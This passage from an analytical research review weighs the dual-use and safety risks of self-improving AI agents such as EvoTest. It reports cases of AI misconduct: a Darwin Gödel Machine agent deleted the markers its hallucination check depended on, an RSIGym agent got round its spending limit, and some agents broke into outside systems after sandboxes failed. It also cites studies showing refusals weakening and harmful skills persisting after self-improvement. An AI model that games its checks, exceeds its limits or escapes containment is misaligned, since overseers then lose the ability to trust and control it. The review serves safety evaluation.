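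The original agent solved 58% of the test tasks on a single attempt. With eight hours of H100 time, which would cost less than $36 to rent, the success rate rose by more than 40% in relative terms, to about 81%.

Wei and colleagues found that rewriting the prompt after each failure had the greatest risk potential. But most of the gain came from more attempts, because the researchers counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The table shows how many of the 36 test tasks remained unsolved on average.

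| Attempts | Plain retrying | Rewriting the prompt after each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 6.7 |

The difference in the first row is probably chance, since no rewriting has happened yet. After ten attempts, the agent had solved about 81% of the tasks either way. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a small budget makes a hacking agent more capable, but weak evidence that learning from failure makes it more capable.

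*Hippo* (2026) reports a similar effect on web tasks. An agent without memory succeeded on 64.3% of individual attempts but solved 73.6% of tasks at least once in eight attempts. The paper therefore proposes that a self-improving method should have to beat plain retrying. Retrying is less likely to explain EvoTest's results because EvoTest's score averages all fifty attempts, so extra attempts alone don't raise it.

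### The two loops compared

The Princeton prompt-rewriting loop has the same basic structure as EvoTest: after each attempt, a model reads the transcript and changes the prompt.

| Part | EvoTest | Prompt rewriting by Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The whole playthrough | The latest failed attempt, with long outputs shortened, and the reason it ended |
| Prompt | A full rewrite with useful commands, warnings and a plan for exploring | Added advice: one thing to stop doing and one to three things to try |
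| Memory | A store of commands that raised the score | Earlier advice, which the model merges into the new advice |
| Selection | A rule for choosing between old and new configurations | None: the next attempt always uses the latest advice |
| Rewriting model | Usually a stronger model | The same model that attempts the task |

EvoTest is more elaborate, but some of its extra parts would be of little use in these exercises. Text games award points for partial progress, while these exercises only check whether the flag is correct. EvoTest's memory of successful commands would therefore stay empty until the agent had already solved the task. Its selection rule would also help little, because every failed configuration would have an average score of zero. Prompt rewriting would be the easiest part to reuse, and Wei and colleagues had already published a simple version of it.

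### Verifiers and resets

Both loops depend on a verifier and the ability to reset and retry the task. Games always provide these, and so does a capture-the-flag exercise on the attacker's own computer.

Outside such exercises, attackers can still often verify success. Wei and colleagues point out that an attacker who gains access to a system or extracts hidden information can usually tell that the attack worked.

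Resets are harder to get. A login page may lock an account after several wrong passwords, and a website may block an address that sends it suspicious requests, so each failure changes the conditions for the next attempt. Wei and colleagues assume that the attacker gets only one attempt in such cases, which rules out retrying and prompt rewriting on the target itself.

An attacker with only one attempt can still improve the agent beforehand. With a single attempt per task, the agent failed an average of 16.2 of the 36 test tasks, and redesigning the workflow reduced that to about 13. The evidence on retraining is mixed. Wei and colleagues report that training on just 33 successful attempts improved the agent's results on the test tasks, but they also count 16.8 failures after that training, slightly more than before. The agent also got stuck repeating itself about twice as often after longer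 training.

Attackers may also be able to practise on a copy of the target. *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an attacker can obtain the target's software and run it privately. This is easy with open-source software but much harder with a company's internal systems, because an outsider can't see exactly how the company has set them up. Lockouts therefore limit the loop more during the attack itself than during preparation.

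Practice on realistic software also costs more than $36. *SelfOp* (Ullah, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one pass through a benchmark of 1,507 flaws in real software at about $3,000, or $2 per task. At that rate, attempting 200 practice tasks once would cost about $400. That could discourage a hobbyist, but probably not a criminal group that expects to make money.

### Stronger models and harder targets

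The Princeton experiment is a poor guide to what agents can do now. Its agent solved about 3 of the 40 exercises in Cybench, a harder set from four competitions, with one attempt at each. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that scores on this benchmark rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025.

Several studies from 2026 found large gains from improvement loops in hacking, although better models seemed to make EvoTest's loop unnecessary on *Zork1*. The closest to EvoTest is *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), which rewrites the agent's prompts, its library of skills and the code that filters what it sees. After each failure, a model diagnoses what went wrong and rates the agent's progress from 0 to 100, which replaces the partial credit that a game would provide. The system then creates several variants of the most promising versions,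 with at most 16 attempts per task.

Fan and colleagues compared CyberEvolver with 16 plain retries, using four models on four sets of tasks. CyberEvolver solved 13.6 percentage points more tasks on average, and the gains ranged from 5 to 39 points. Because both agents had the same number of attempts, this is much better evidence that learning from failure helps than the Princeton results are.

They also tested a simpler method that rewrites only a playbook of advice. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with Kimi-K2.5, one of the four models, and a budget of 16 attempts.

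| Tasks | Plain retries | Rewriting a playbook | CyberEvolver |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-level capture-the-flag | 39.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 |
| Simulated break-ins | 60.6 | 54.5 | 72.7 |
| Flaws in real software, not described in advance | 20.0 | 27.5 | 37.5 |

The playbook did worse than plain retrying on the simulated break-ins, so how a loop rewrites the agent seems to matter a great deal. But there were only 33 simulated break-ins, so CyberEvolver's 12-percentage-point lead over plain retrying amounts to four tasks.

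Ullah and colleagues had agents reproduce known flaws in real software. After practising on fewer than 200 tasks and revising their own written instructions, GPT-5.4 improved from solving 49% of the test tasks to 67.5%, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini improved from 38% to 55%. Extra attempts can't explain these gains, because the agents had only one attempt per test task. With 80 test tasks, each percentage is uncertain by about 11 points either way.

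The instructions also helped other models. GPT-5.4-mini reached 65% with the instructions that GPT-5.4 had written, more than with its own. EvoHunt, the system that Wang and colleagues built, produced a similar result. It started with an empty playbook, practised on 813 published flaws from 2023 to 2025, and was then tested on 371 from early 2026. GPT-5.4 produced working demonstrations for 23 of these, up from four without the playbook. A playbook developed with another model, GLM-5.1, raised the success rates of two smaller models from 2.4% to 6.5% and from 1.1% to 4.6%.

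These success rates are low, but the written lessons are much more useful to an attacker than a walkthrough of *Detective*, because they also work on software the first agent never saw. So the same kind of loop that produces a harmless file after a game could produce a dangerous one after practice on real software.

Some of these systems have already found flaws outside benchmarks. EvoHunt has led to 28 confirmed reports of flaws in 18 open-source projects. Ullah and colleagues also cite AgentFlow, which automatically searches for better ways to organise a team of agents and found ten previously unknown flaws in Chrome, two of them critical.

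### How much EvoTest adds

These experiments show that this kind of loop also works when the task is hacking instead of a game, so a method tested in a harmless setting can still be used for harm. Wei and colleagues write that their work "inevitably poses a dual-use risk", Fan and colleagues describe self-improving hacking agents as "inherently dual-use", and neither team places the risk in the distant future.

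But the evidence also suggests that EvoTest's marginal risk may be small. The Princeton loop was simpler and came before EvoTest. The CyberEvolver paper doesn't cite EvoTest, which makes it more likely that the team arrived at its method independently, though EvoTest could still have influenced it indirectly.

The main reason for doubt is that CyberEvolver did better than the playbook method. This shows that more thorough rewriting can help in hacking, and EvoTest also rewrites more than a prompt. However, CyberEvolver has parts designed for security tasks, including its failure diagnosis and progress ratings. Fan and colleagues did not include EvoTest in their comparison, so it is unclear whether it would do better than 16 plain retries on the same tasks.

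### Agents that repair software

The same kind of loop can help defenders. *Reinforcement Building* (Lbath, Delaitre and colleagues, 2026) used one to improve agents that repair known flaws. With one attempt at each of 200 tasks, the success rate of the open model Gemma-4-31B rose from 45.5% to 77.7%, and that of the much smaller Gemma-4-E4B rose from 4.8% to 40.8%. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, did the rewriting, so the repair models did not achieve these gains alone.

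Lbath and colleagues kept a proposed change only if it helped on separate tasks, and they rejected the proposals in 17 of 22 rounds. Five proposals for the smaller model lowered its success rate by more than 30 points. The Princeton loop had no such test and used whatever advice the model wrote last, which may help explain why it gained so little over plain retrying.

Lbath and colleagues also found that a configuration built for one model doesn't necessarily help another, unlike the written lessons from SelfOp and EvoHunt. This is probably because many of their changes corrected one model's habits. Gemma-4-31B, for instance, often repeated the same command until it ran out of steps. The written lessons describe how software fails, which is useful to any model.

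An earlier repair agent, EvoRepair, stores lessons from past repairs. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning from Repair Experience* that it repaired 90.46% of the flaws in two benchmarks. But it retried unrepaired flaws over several rounds, so some of that success may come from extra attempts. When Lbath and colleagues tested EvoRepair with Gemma-4-31B and one attempt per task, it raised the success rate from 45.5% to only 50.5%.

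Defenders can reset their own software freely, but attackers can verify success more reliably. An attacker can tell whether a break-in worked, but a repair that stops one known attack may fail against a slight variation or break something else. Lbath and colleagues had to add several checks during training to avoid rewarding repairs that merely hid the problem.

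## Experiments on whether self-improving agents become less safe

Lbath and colleagues had to stop their repair agents from earning rewards by hiding faults instead of fixing them. Misevolution, in which self-improvement makes an agent less safe without anyone intending it, can begin this way even when the practice tasks are harmless. An agent could therefore pick up unsafe habits from such tasks and keep them, even if nothing else it learned was useful elsewhere.

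Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for misevolution in four parts of an agent: its model's weights, its memory, its tools and its workflow (how it divides a task into steps and combines the results). They mostly took self-improving systems that other researchers had built to raise performance, and checked how safely the agents behaved after improving themselves.

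### Lessons stored in memory

The memory experiment is the closest to EvoTest, because the model's weights stayed the same and only the text in its prompt changed. It used SE-Agent, a coding agent that summarises its past attempts as strategies and reads them before new tasks. Shao and colleagues ran it on a large open model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, and had it practise fixing bugs in real software for three rounds. They then gave it 160 requests to write malicious code, taken from the RedCode-Gen test.

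Without the strategies, the agent refused 159 of 160 requests (99.4%) and produced the harmful code for 1 (0.6%). With the strategies in its prompt, it refused 87 (54.4%), produced the harmful code for 33 (20.6%), and did neither for the other 40.

The strategies came from ordinary software repair, so the drop is surprising. But the experiment doesn't show which part of the text caused it. Any long passage about coding might lead a model to treat the next request as another coding job, and a comparison with unrelated text of the same length would help rule this out. The experiment also covered only one model and one test.

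Shao and colleagues recovered some of the lost safety with a small change to the prompt, telling the agent that its memories were for reference only and that it had to decide independently. Refusals rose to 66.9% and harmful completions fell to 13.1%. The effect therefore seems to depend partly on how much authority the prompt gives to past lessons. EvoTest gives them more authority, since its Evolver is supposed to turn a hint about using the memory into a rule.

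Lessons can also mislead an agent about what people need. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of earlier actions and feedback followed by a new request. In a medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing to someone who had been shot. With the history, leading models acted against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. Without it, they never did. Because the researchers wrote the histories, the 60% figure reflects how easily a misleading pattern can steer an agent, not how often such a pattern arises in normal use.

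A simulation of customer service suggests how a self-improving agent could become less safe. The agent handled 100 rounds of requests, and the researchers tested it on ten queries after every ten rounds. It behaved safely until a sudden collapse at round 60. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Ten queries are too few to measure the size of the collapse, but the timing is informative because a safety check at round 50 would have found nothing wrong.

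### Weights, tools and workflows

Safety declined more gradually with retraining. In Absolute-Zero, one of the systems in the study, a model invents coding problems, solves them, and learns from whether its answers were right. Every version that Shao and colleagues tested was less safe after this training. They also trained two models themselves for 200 steps, and safety drifted down during training even though the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful.

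Some of these models had never had the usual training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, so they are poor stand-ins for commercial ones. But a Llama model with that training also became less safe after learning from model-generated planning tasks. SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer, began carrying out harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicking on phishing sites it had previously avoided. Safety training afterwards helped only a little. It raised one Absolute-Zero model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the level before self-training.

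The tool experiments are weaker evidence that self-improvement makes agents less safe. In 25 test cases, an agent first received a harmless task for which it might write a tool, such as unpacking an archive of files. It then received a similar task with a hidden danger, such as an archive designed to overwrite a system file. Eight models handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average, with rates from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. In some cases the tool was faulty, and in others the agent used a sound tool carelessly. These results show that agents write and reuse insecure tools, but a model might write equally insecure code if it received the dangerous task first.

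Agents that took tools from the internet did worse. Shao and colleagues made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, then asked agents to turn each sample into a tool. The most cautious model refused only 7.28% of them. When told to check whether the project was safe, it refused 69.0%. Much of the problem was therefore that the agent didn't look for danger unless told to.

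In the workflow experiment, a program called AFlow spent 20 rounds searching for the arrangement of steps that solved the most programming exercises. The winning arrangement, which looks harmless, had the model write three solutions independently and then choose among them. But the choosing step tended to pick detailed solutions, and in response to one request for malware, it picked a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message.

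The table compares the memory and workflow results on the 160 malicious requests, in per cent. The two experiments used different models.

| Set-up | Refused | Harmful code produced |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent, no stored lessons | 99.4 | 0.6 |
| With stored lessons | 54.4 | 20.6 |
| With lessons marked as reference only | 66.9 | 13.1 |
| Original workflow | 36.3 | 54.4 |
| Optimised workflow | 5.6 | 83.1 |
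| Optimised workflow with a safety reminder | 13.1 | 77.5 |

The model in the workflow experiment complied with most requests from the start, so the new workflow mainly made a permissive agent more effective. The memory result is more worrying because that agent had refused almost everything.

### Skills that outlast the task

The researchers gave SE-Agent malicious requests after its practice was over. Mao and colleagues studied what happens when harmful requests arrive during practice and the agent saves what it did as a skill. In their example, a user asks a coding agent to install a script that sends private settings files to a team server, and to save this as the standard procedure. Much later, someone else asks only for the standard scripts. The agent follows its saved skill and sends that person's private settings to an outside address.

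To isolate this effect, Mao and colleagues started every task in a fresh container with an empty conversation, so only the skill library carried over between tasks. They built 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Each sequence alternated nine malicious tasks with nine related harmless ones, in blocks of three, and the agent could revise its skills after each block. The sequence ended with three new harmless tasks that contained no attack. Any harm the agent caused in those three tasks probably came from the library, since agents without one caused almost none.

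The team tested four agents, including Claude Code and Codex, with several methods of writing skills, for a total of 21 combinations, all running on MiniMax-M2.7. Agents wrote unsafe skills in all 21 combinations, retrieved them in the final tasks in 19, and caused harm by following them in 15. Agents using the EvoSkill method caused harm in 25% to 31% of the final tasks, while those using SkillOpt never did.

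Learning skills raised agents' success rate on harmless tasks in 15 combinations. It also raised the rate at which they completed malicious tasks in 17, an increase that measuring performance alone would not have revealed.

Replacing the malicious tasks with harmless ones cut average harm in the final tasks from 13.1% to 1.5%, which suggests that agents rarely invent harmful procedures from harmless work. However, in a separate test of two combinations, harm was 16.0% before any malicious task and rose to 35.3% after the first three. If the conditions were comparable, those two combinations would account for nearly all the harm in the 1.5% average over 21 combinations, and the other 19 would have caused almost none. The danger from harmless practice is therefore probably low for most of these agents but uncertain for some.

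Mao and colleagues also tried to prevent the harm with a system called SafeEvolve. When an agent writes a skill, one model marks the unsafe passages and another deletes or narrows them. SafeEvolve also counts harmful outcomes and retires skills linked to too many of them. On one agent with two skill-writing methods, this cut harm in the final tasks from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the share of those tasks the agent finished also fell, from 53.3% to 40.7%. A gentler version brought harm down to 5.3% with almost no loss of useful work.

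A control version that judged skills only by their usefulness reduced harm to 8.0% and raised the share of finished tasks to 72.0%. So discarding skills that don't help achieves most of the safety gain, at least in this setting. But the agent still caused twice as much harm as it did with SafeEvolve, because a skill can be both useful and unsafe.

### A check that an agent satisfied by deleting the evidence

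Self-improvement can also undermine the test meant to guide it. The clearest example comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a coding agent edits its own program.

It starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, the software picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent gets an analysis of its failures and a proposal for one new feature, which it writes into its own code. The new version then attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it can still edit code. Keeping weaker versions matters because some of the best agents descended from ones that had scored worse than their parents.

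The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same during the main run. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a set of software repair tasks, up from 20.0%. In a second experiment, on programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Useful changes included replacing a single passage in a file instead of overwriting the whole file, and making several attempts and choosing the best. The changes also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of repair tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%.

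Zhang and colleagues then applied the same process to a safety problem. In long sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out imaginary tool calls and results, including reports that tests had passed when no test had run. To detect this, the researchers had the software add markers to the record whenever a real tool ran. If these markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Agents could score up to 2 by avoiding imitations and using real tools throughout.

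One agent scored 1.67 legitimately, in a line of versions that learned to detect and remove invented tool calls. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, by removing the code that wrote the markers, although its instructions said not to change them. Without markers in the record, the model had none to imitate and the check found nothing, but the model kept inventing tool calls.

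The agent may have disabled the check by accident while tidying the code, rather than deciding to cheat. Its edit replaced the markers with a tidier format, and a comment in the code describes the change that way. The selection process would have rewarded the edit in either case, because it depended only on the score. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that such cases were more common when it was visible.

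This is one case in an experiment with three test tasks, and it caused no harm. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behaviour in any of their agents. They are confident that their work was never unsafe, but write that "scaled up versions of it could be".

### How far the results apply to text games

The agents in these experiments practised on coding, planning, computer use and customer service, so the results apply to EvoTest only by analogy, and the analogy is better for some failures than for others.

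A failure like the one in the Darwin Gödel Machine is unlikely in EvoTest, because the score that guides selection comes from the game program, which the agent's rewrites don't change. An agent could still collect points without getting closer to the end of the story, since designers often awarded points for exploring. Playing this way would be ineffective but wouldn't make the agent unsafe.

Weaker refusals are harder to rule out. SE-Agent's practice was harmless too, and its refusals still fell by almost half. But its lessons and the harmful requests were both about writing code, so the lessons appeared relevant to the requests. A list of rooms and commands from *Library* has much less to do with a request for malware. The low rate of harm after harmless practice in the skills experiment is also mildly reassuring.

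Text games sometimes reward acts that would be crimes outside the story. In *Detective*, the agent earns points for picking up a gun and later has to shoot a man, so its prompt comes to include both as steps towards winning. A model given this prompt probably treats the events as fiction, but retraining a model on thousands of violent playthroughs might affect how it behaves outside the game. Shao and colleagues mention earlier work on "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on insecure code made it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Those researchers chose the unsafe examples deliberately, and fictional violence may not have the same effect, but the possibility matters for the proposal to combine EvoTest with slow retraining.

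Researchers could test the prompt version with little compute by giving a model the 160 RedCode-Gen requests under four conditions: with the almost empty prompt that EvoTest starts from, with the final *Detective* prompt, with the final *Library* prompt, and with an unrelated text of similar length. If refusals fell only after *Detective*, the violent content would be a likely cause. If they fell equally after all three long texts, length would be a better explanation than anything the agent learned. To test retraining, researchers could run standard tests of harmful requests on models before and after game training, and on copies trained on maths instead.

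### Text games as tests of conduct

Researchers have also used text games for several years to measure bad behaviour. In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released Jiminy Cricket, a set of games by Infocom, the company behind *Zork*, with actions labelled by moral significance. The labels let researchers measure how far an agent got and how much harm it did on the way. MACHIAVELLI, released in 2023, tests whether an AI system plans, exploits or deceives in text-based scenarios.

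Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *TextQuests*, updated the Jiminy Cricket games for modern language models. An agent plays 25 Infocom games for up to 500 steps each. It can return to any earlier point in a game, and in one version of the test it also has the official hint booklets. Progress is the percentage of essential milestones the agent reaches. The harm score is

average harm = (H₁ + H₂ + … + H₂₅) / 25

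where each H is the total for one game, adding up the degree of harm assigned to every harmful action the agent took. An action counts if it is harmful to some degree, even if the story gives a good reason for it.

The table gives some of the scores from August 2025. They illustrate the method, and say little about the models available now.

| Model | Progress, no hints (%) | Progress, with hints (%) | Harm, no hints | Harm, with hints |
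|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8 | 70.0 | 17.2 | 21.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9 | 68.0 | 19.1 | 22.1 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2 | 61.4 | 30.4 | 31.4 |
| o3 | 30.9 | 60.4 | 18.7 | 17.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.4 | 31.8 | 11.7 | 16.8 |

Grok 4 and o3 made almost the same progress, but Grok 4 did far more harm. Conduct therefore depends on more than ability, and a test that measured only progress would not have shown the difference. Differences in ability still make harm scores harder to compare. Hints raised the harm score for nine of the twelve models in the main results, perhaps because an agent that gets further has more opportunities to do harm. A low score, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash's, may partly mean that the agent got stuck. Phan and colleagues recommend dividing harm by the number of steps when attempts differ in length, but this corrects only for time, not for what the agent encountered.

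It is also unclear how well a model's harmful actions in a story predict what it would do outside one. A player who robs a character in *Zork* is usually just playing the game, and a careful model may see it the same way. The scores are better evidence of whether a model avoids needless harm without being told to than of how it would treat a real person.

The Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind TextQuests, scores risk and capabilities separately in its public rankings. According to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, MACHIAVELLI and the TextQuests harm score count towards the risk index, and performance in text adventures counts towards the capabilities index. EvoTest's results would belong in the capabilities index, because the paper measured how quickly agents gained points and reported nothing comparable to a harm score.

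EvoTest could have measured harm in at least one game, because *Zork I* also appears in TextQuests, which labels harmful actions. Someone with EvoTest's logs could replay the agent's commands in the labelled version, if the two editions of the game match closely enough, and plot harm per step over the fifty attempts. TextQuests' own results can't show this trend, because it tests a model once and not as it learns. If harm rose, that would suggest that the agent learns harmful shortcuts when they raise its score, although someone would have to check whether the later parts of the game simply require more violence. If harm stayed flat while scores rose, that would be some evidence that learning to win need not make an agent more ruthless.

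### The claim that the research makes AI safer

Some sandboxed research does provide the safety benefit that He and colleagues claim for their work. Mao and colleagues kept their agents in containers and still produced findings that a developer can use, such as the need to check a skill both when the agent writes it and when the agent retrieves it. They could produce these findings because they measured harm as well as performance.

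The EvoTest experiments did not measure whether agents became less safe. An agent that became better at *Zork1* and less willing to refuse harmful requests would have produced the same results as one that only became better at *Zork1*. It is therefore hard to see how the experiments can count as evidence about safety.

Critics use the word "safetywashing" for presenting gains in ability as gains in safety. They argue that almost any improvement makes a system more reliable at something, so if greater reliability counted as safety, nearly all AI research would be safety research. This objection applies even if the work is not dangerous. Companies also have commercial reasons to want agents that learn faster, and would probably pay for that work without any safety argument.

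Safety researchers could use EvoTest's code as Shao and colleagues used SE-Agent, AFlow and Absolute-Zero, which were all developed to raise performance. A defender of EvoTest could fairly argue that nobody can study the safety of self-improving agents until someone has built them. But the safety benefit would then come from whoever runs the safety experiment.

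## Incident reports: what a sandbox does and does not confine

He and colleagues use the word "sandboxed" only in their ethics statement, and they don't explain what the sandbox consists of. An experiment like theirs has at least four boundaries that could contain its effects:

- the game program, which accepts only game commands
- the computer that runs the code the agent generates
- the network connection
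- publication, which separates what the researchers know from what everyone knows

An experiment can be closed at one of these boundaries and open at another.

### The game and the generated code

The six games are programs for the Z-machine, an imaginary computer that Infocom designed so that one game file could run on many brands of computer. Jericho passes the Actor's commands to an emulator, a program that imitates the Z-machine. A Z-machine game can't open a network connection or start another program, so the Actor's commands are very unlikely to affect anything outside the game. If the Actor typed an instruction to erase the computer's files, the game would reject it as an unrecognized command.

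In many of these games, the ordinary command "save" writes a file to the disk, which is harmless but is an effect outside the story. The EvoTest code includes files ending in .qzl, the usual extension for saved games of this kind, so a human or agent has probably used the command at some point.

The Evolver's Python function for summarising progress, extract_state, runs outside the game. If the game's text mentions a scroll that reveals a map, for example, the function might return "Milestone: Found the map." The surrounding software adds this summary to the Actor's prompt at every step, so a session of fifty attempts can run such functions more than 5,000 times.

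The Evolver's instructions are to keep the function simple, look for particular phrases in the game's text, and leave out comments. These rules make bugs less likely, but they are requests to a language model and don't restrict what the function can do. Unless other software restricts it, a Python function can connect to the internet and read or delete any file that the person running the experiment can.

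He and colleagues describe no such restriction in the paper, its appendices, or the README, the guide that accompanies their code. In the README, they tell users to set up a Python "virtual environment", which keeps the software packages of different projects apart but does not isolate the running code. They also tell users to store the key to their model account in a file in the project folder, where the function could presumably read it. The code may include protection that they did not mention. They report no accidents, and nothing suggests that any of these functions did more than summarise a game.

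Serious harm from the function is unlikely, because the Evolver's task does not require it to write anything harmful and the text it reads comes from well-known games. That could change if someone ran EvoTest on a game from an untrustworthy source, which is easy because the software accepts other game files. A hostile author could write game text that influences the Evolver, and through it the code that runs on the user's computer. Two of the EvoTest researchers, Yufei He and Bryan Hooi, co-wrote a 2026 paper on a related attack, in which an attacker injects text to keep control of self-evolving agents, called "zombie agents".

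The extract_state function would be easier to isolate than most generated code, because it takes in one piece of text and returns another, and could do so without access to files or the network. Stanford's computer security course, CS155, lists AI agents as a source of untrusted code, along with mobile apps and browser extensions. It teaches several ways to confine such code, including running it in a virtual machine and intercepting its requests to the operating system. Yet in the experiment as He and colleagues describe it, the old game runs inside a kind of virtual machine, while the newly written code runs outside it.

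### Experiments that describe their isolation

The agents in Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite their own programs. The safeguards include a sandbox, a time limit that stops programs stuck in an endless loop, and a record of changes that lets someone trace a bad change to its origin. These measures didn't prevent one agent from deleting its safety check's markers, because it did so entirely inside the sandbox.

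In *Agents of Change*, Belle, Barnes and colleagues (2025) used language models to improve an AI player of the board game *Settlers of Catan*. In one version, a team of agents started with a blank file and rewrote the player's program over ten rounds. Belle and colleagues write that all generated code is "sandboxed and manually reviewed, with no access to external systems".

Manual review is practical when there is little code to read. Ten rounds with each of three models produce about thirty programs. EvoTest would produce almost 600 functions across six games and two Actor models, even if the Evolver wrote only one per update. Each function is short, but a reviewer would have to approve it before the next attempt could begin, delaying an update that otherwise takes less than a minute.

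*Agents of Change* also does not make clear when the review took place. Belle and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that the agents improve with "no human intervention". Reviewers may have approved each program without changing it, or they may have read the code only after it had run, too late to prevent harm.

The ethical statement's claim about external systems seems to cover only the generated player, because some of the agents that help write the player can search the web and read local files. Searching for board game strategies is reasonable, but a web search sends text out and brings in text written by strangers, so the whole system is less closed than the statement suggests.

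Generated code can also fail without anyone attacking it. When agents wrote a *Catan* player, only 35% to 50% of iterations were free of errors, depending on the model. Most of these errors just stop the program, but they are a good reason to run generated code where it can't damage anything else.

*RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) builds isolation into the research environment. An AI agent acts as a researcher and tries to improve another AI system by changing its training data, training settings or configuration. The agent works in a container that lacks the specialised processors needed for training. To train or test a model, it has to send a request to a separate service, which checks the agent's permissions and remaining budget before doing the work. These services keep their own records, so the researchers don't have to rely on what the agent reports.

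In one run, Meng and colleagues cut off the agent's access to the public internet, leaving it only the research services and copies of standard software packages. Early in the run, the agent tried to set up a connection that the rules did not allow, and the restriction blocked it. A single blocked attempt is better evidence of confinement than a description of the sandbox, but it doesn't show that every other route was closed.

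The isolation doesn't seem to have hurt the run much. The run took about eleven and a half hours and $469 of a $500 budget. The resulting system succeeded in 21 of 267 attempts at command-line tasks, down from 28 for the starting system. But a similar run with network access also made the system worse, ending at 23. With one run of each kind, a difference of two attempts could easily be chance.

In a different run, the same model got round its spending limit, and the researchers stopped it after a monitoring agent reported the behaviour. One restriction therefore held and another failed in the same environment, and the researchers caught the failure because they used monitoring as well as restrictions.

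| Set-up | Code the agents could produce | Protection described | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoTest | A short function that summarises the game | None for the function | Open, to reach the language models |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | New versions of the agent's own program | Sandbox, time limits, record of changes | Limited |
| *Agents of Change* | A program that plays the game | Sandbox and manual review | Closed to the generated code, but some agents can search the web |
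| RSIGym | Research code, training data and configurations | Container, permission checks, separate records, monitoring | Set for each run, and closed to the public internet in one |

EvoTest has the least protection in this comparison, but its agents can also do the least. A function that summarises a game doesn't need the same controls as an agent that trains other models. One sentence on how the software runs this function would have shown whether it runs inside the sandbox.

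### Open networks and the 2026 incidents

EvoTest needs a network connection unless the user runs the language models on their own hardware. By default, all requests go through OpenRouter, a service that forwards them to many companies' models. Most of the data sent is text from a public game. The responses include code for the Evolver's new function, which the computer then runs. A user could limit the connection to OpenRouter's address, which would keep the experiment working and leave a faulty function with almost nowhere to send data.

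Two AI companies had serious containment failures in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents working on a security test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for several days, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In September, Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises that should have had no internet connection.

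The Anthropic incidents show most clearly that a setting can be open when the people responsible for it believe it is closed. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic did not find one incident, from January, until August, after an earlier search had missed it. The company believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. It also calls secure infrastructure "only one of several necessary layers of defense". Both points are reasonable, since isolation protects people only if someone has set it up correctly.

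An open connection may cause no trouble most of the time. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records of runs in which it thought a model could have had internet access, and found three incidents involving six runs. A later search of about 481 million records, many from other kinds of task, found no cases of similar severity beyond the four already known. Automated searches can miss things, as the first one did, so these counts may be too low. But if harm is this rare, an experimenter can run an open system for months without trouble and reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that it is closed.

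Researchers who describe an experiment as sandboxed should test the sandbox's boundary. For EvoTest, they could do this in a few minutes by replacing extract_state with a harmless function that tries to read a test file and open a web page, then checking whether either attempt succeeds.

The incidents are much weaker evidence about how likely an accident is in a text game. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the OpenAI investigation, reports that an unreleased model was responsible for most of the activity and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%. The main EvoTest experiments used models from 2025. The agents in the incidents also had broad access to computers, and the Anthropic runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, whereas the Actor can type only 110 commands per game.

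The tasks also differed. The agents in the incidents were working on hacking exercises, so breaking into a system was close to what their instructions called for, whereas an agent playing *Detective* would gain no points by doing so. Anthropic's models ran without the safeguards against hacking that come with its released models. They pursued only the exercise, and the company thinks similar incidents are unlikely in ordinary use.

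Some of these differences could disappear when other people use the code. Users can choose a different Actor or Evolver by changing a model's name in the command that starts EvoTest. If they choose a much stronger Evolver, a set-up that was safe enough with o3 would run the stronger model's code with no other change. Anyone who switches models should check the boundaries again.

They would also need a way to notice a failure. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with advances in AI. The full logs that He and colleagues promise would show every command the Actor typed and every configuration the Evolver produced. A reader could inspect the text of each function but might not be able to tell which files or addresses it used when it ran.

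### The "non-physical" argument

He et al. describe their environment as controlled, non-physical and not part of the real world. Being non-physical is a weak defence by itself, because software can do a great deal of harm without a body. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers attempts to use Claude for hacking, fraud, surveillance, influence campaigns and other misuse, which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

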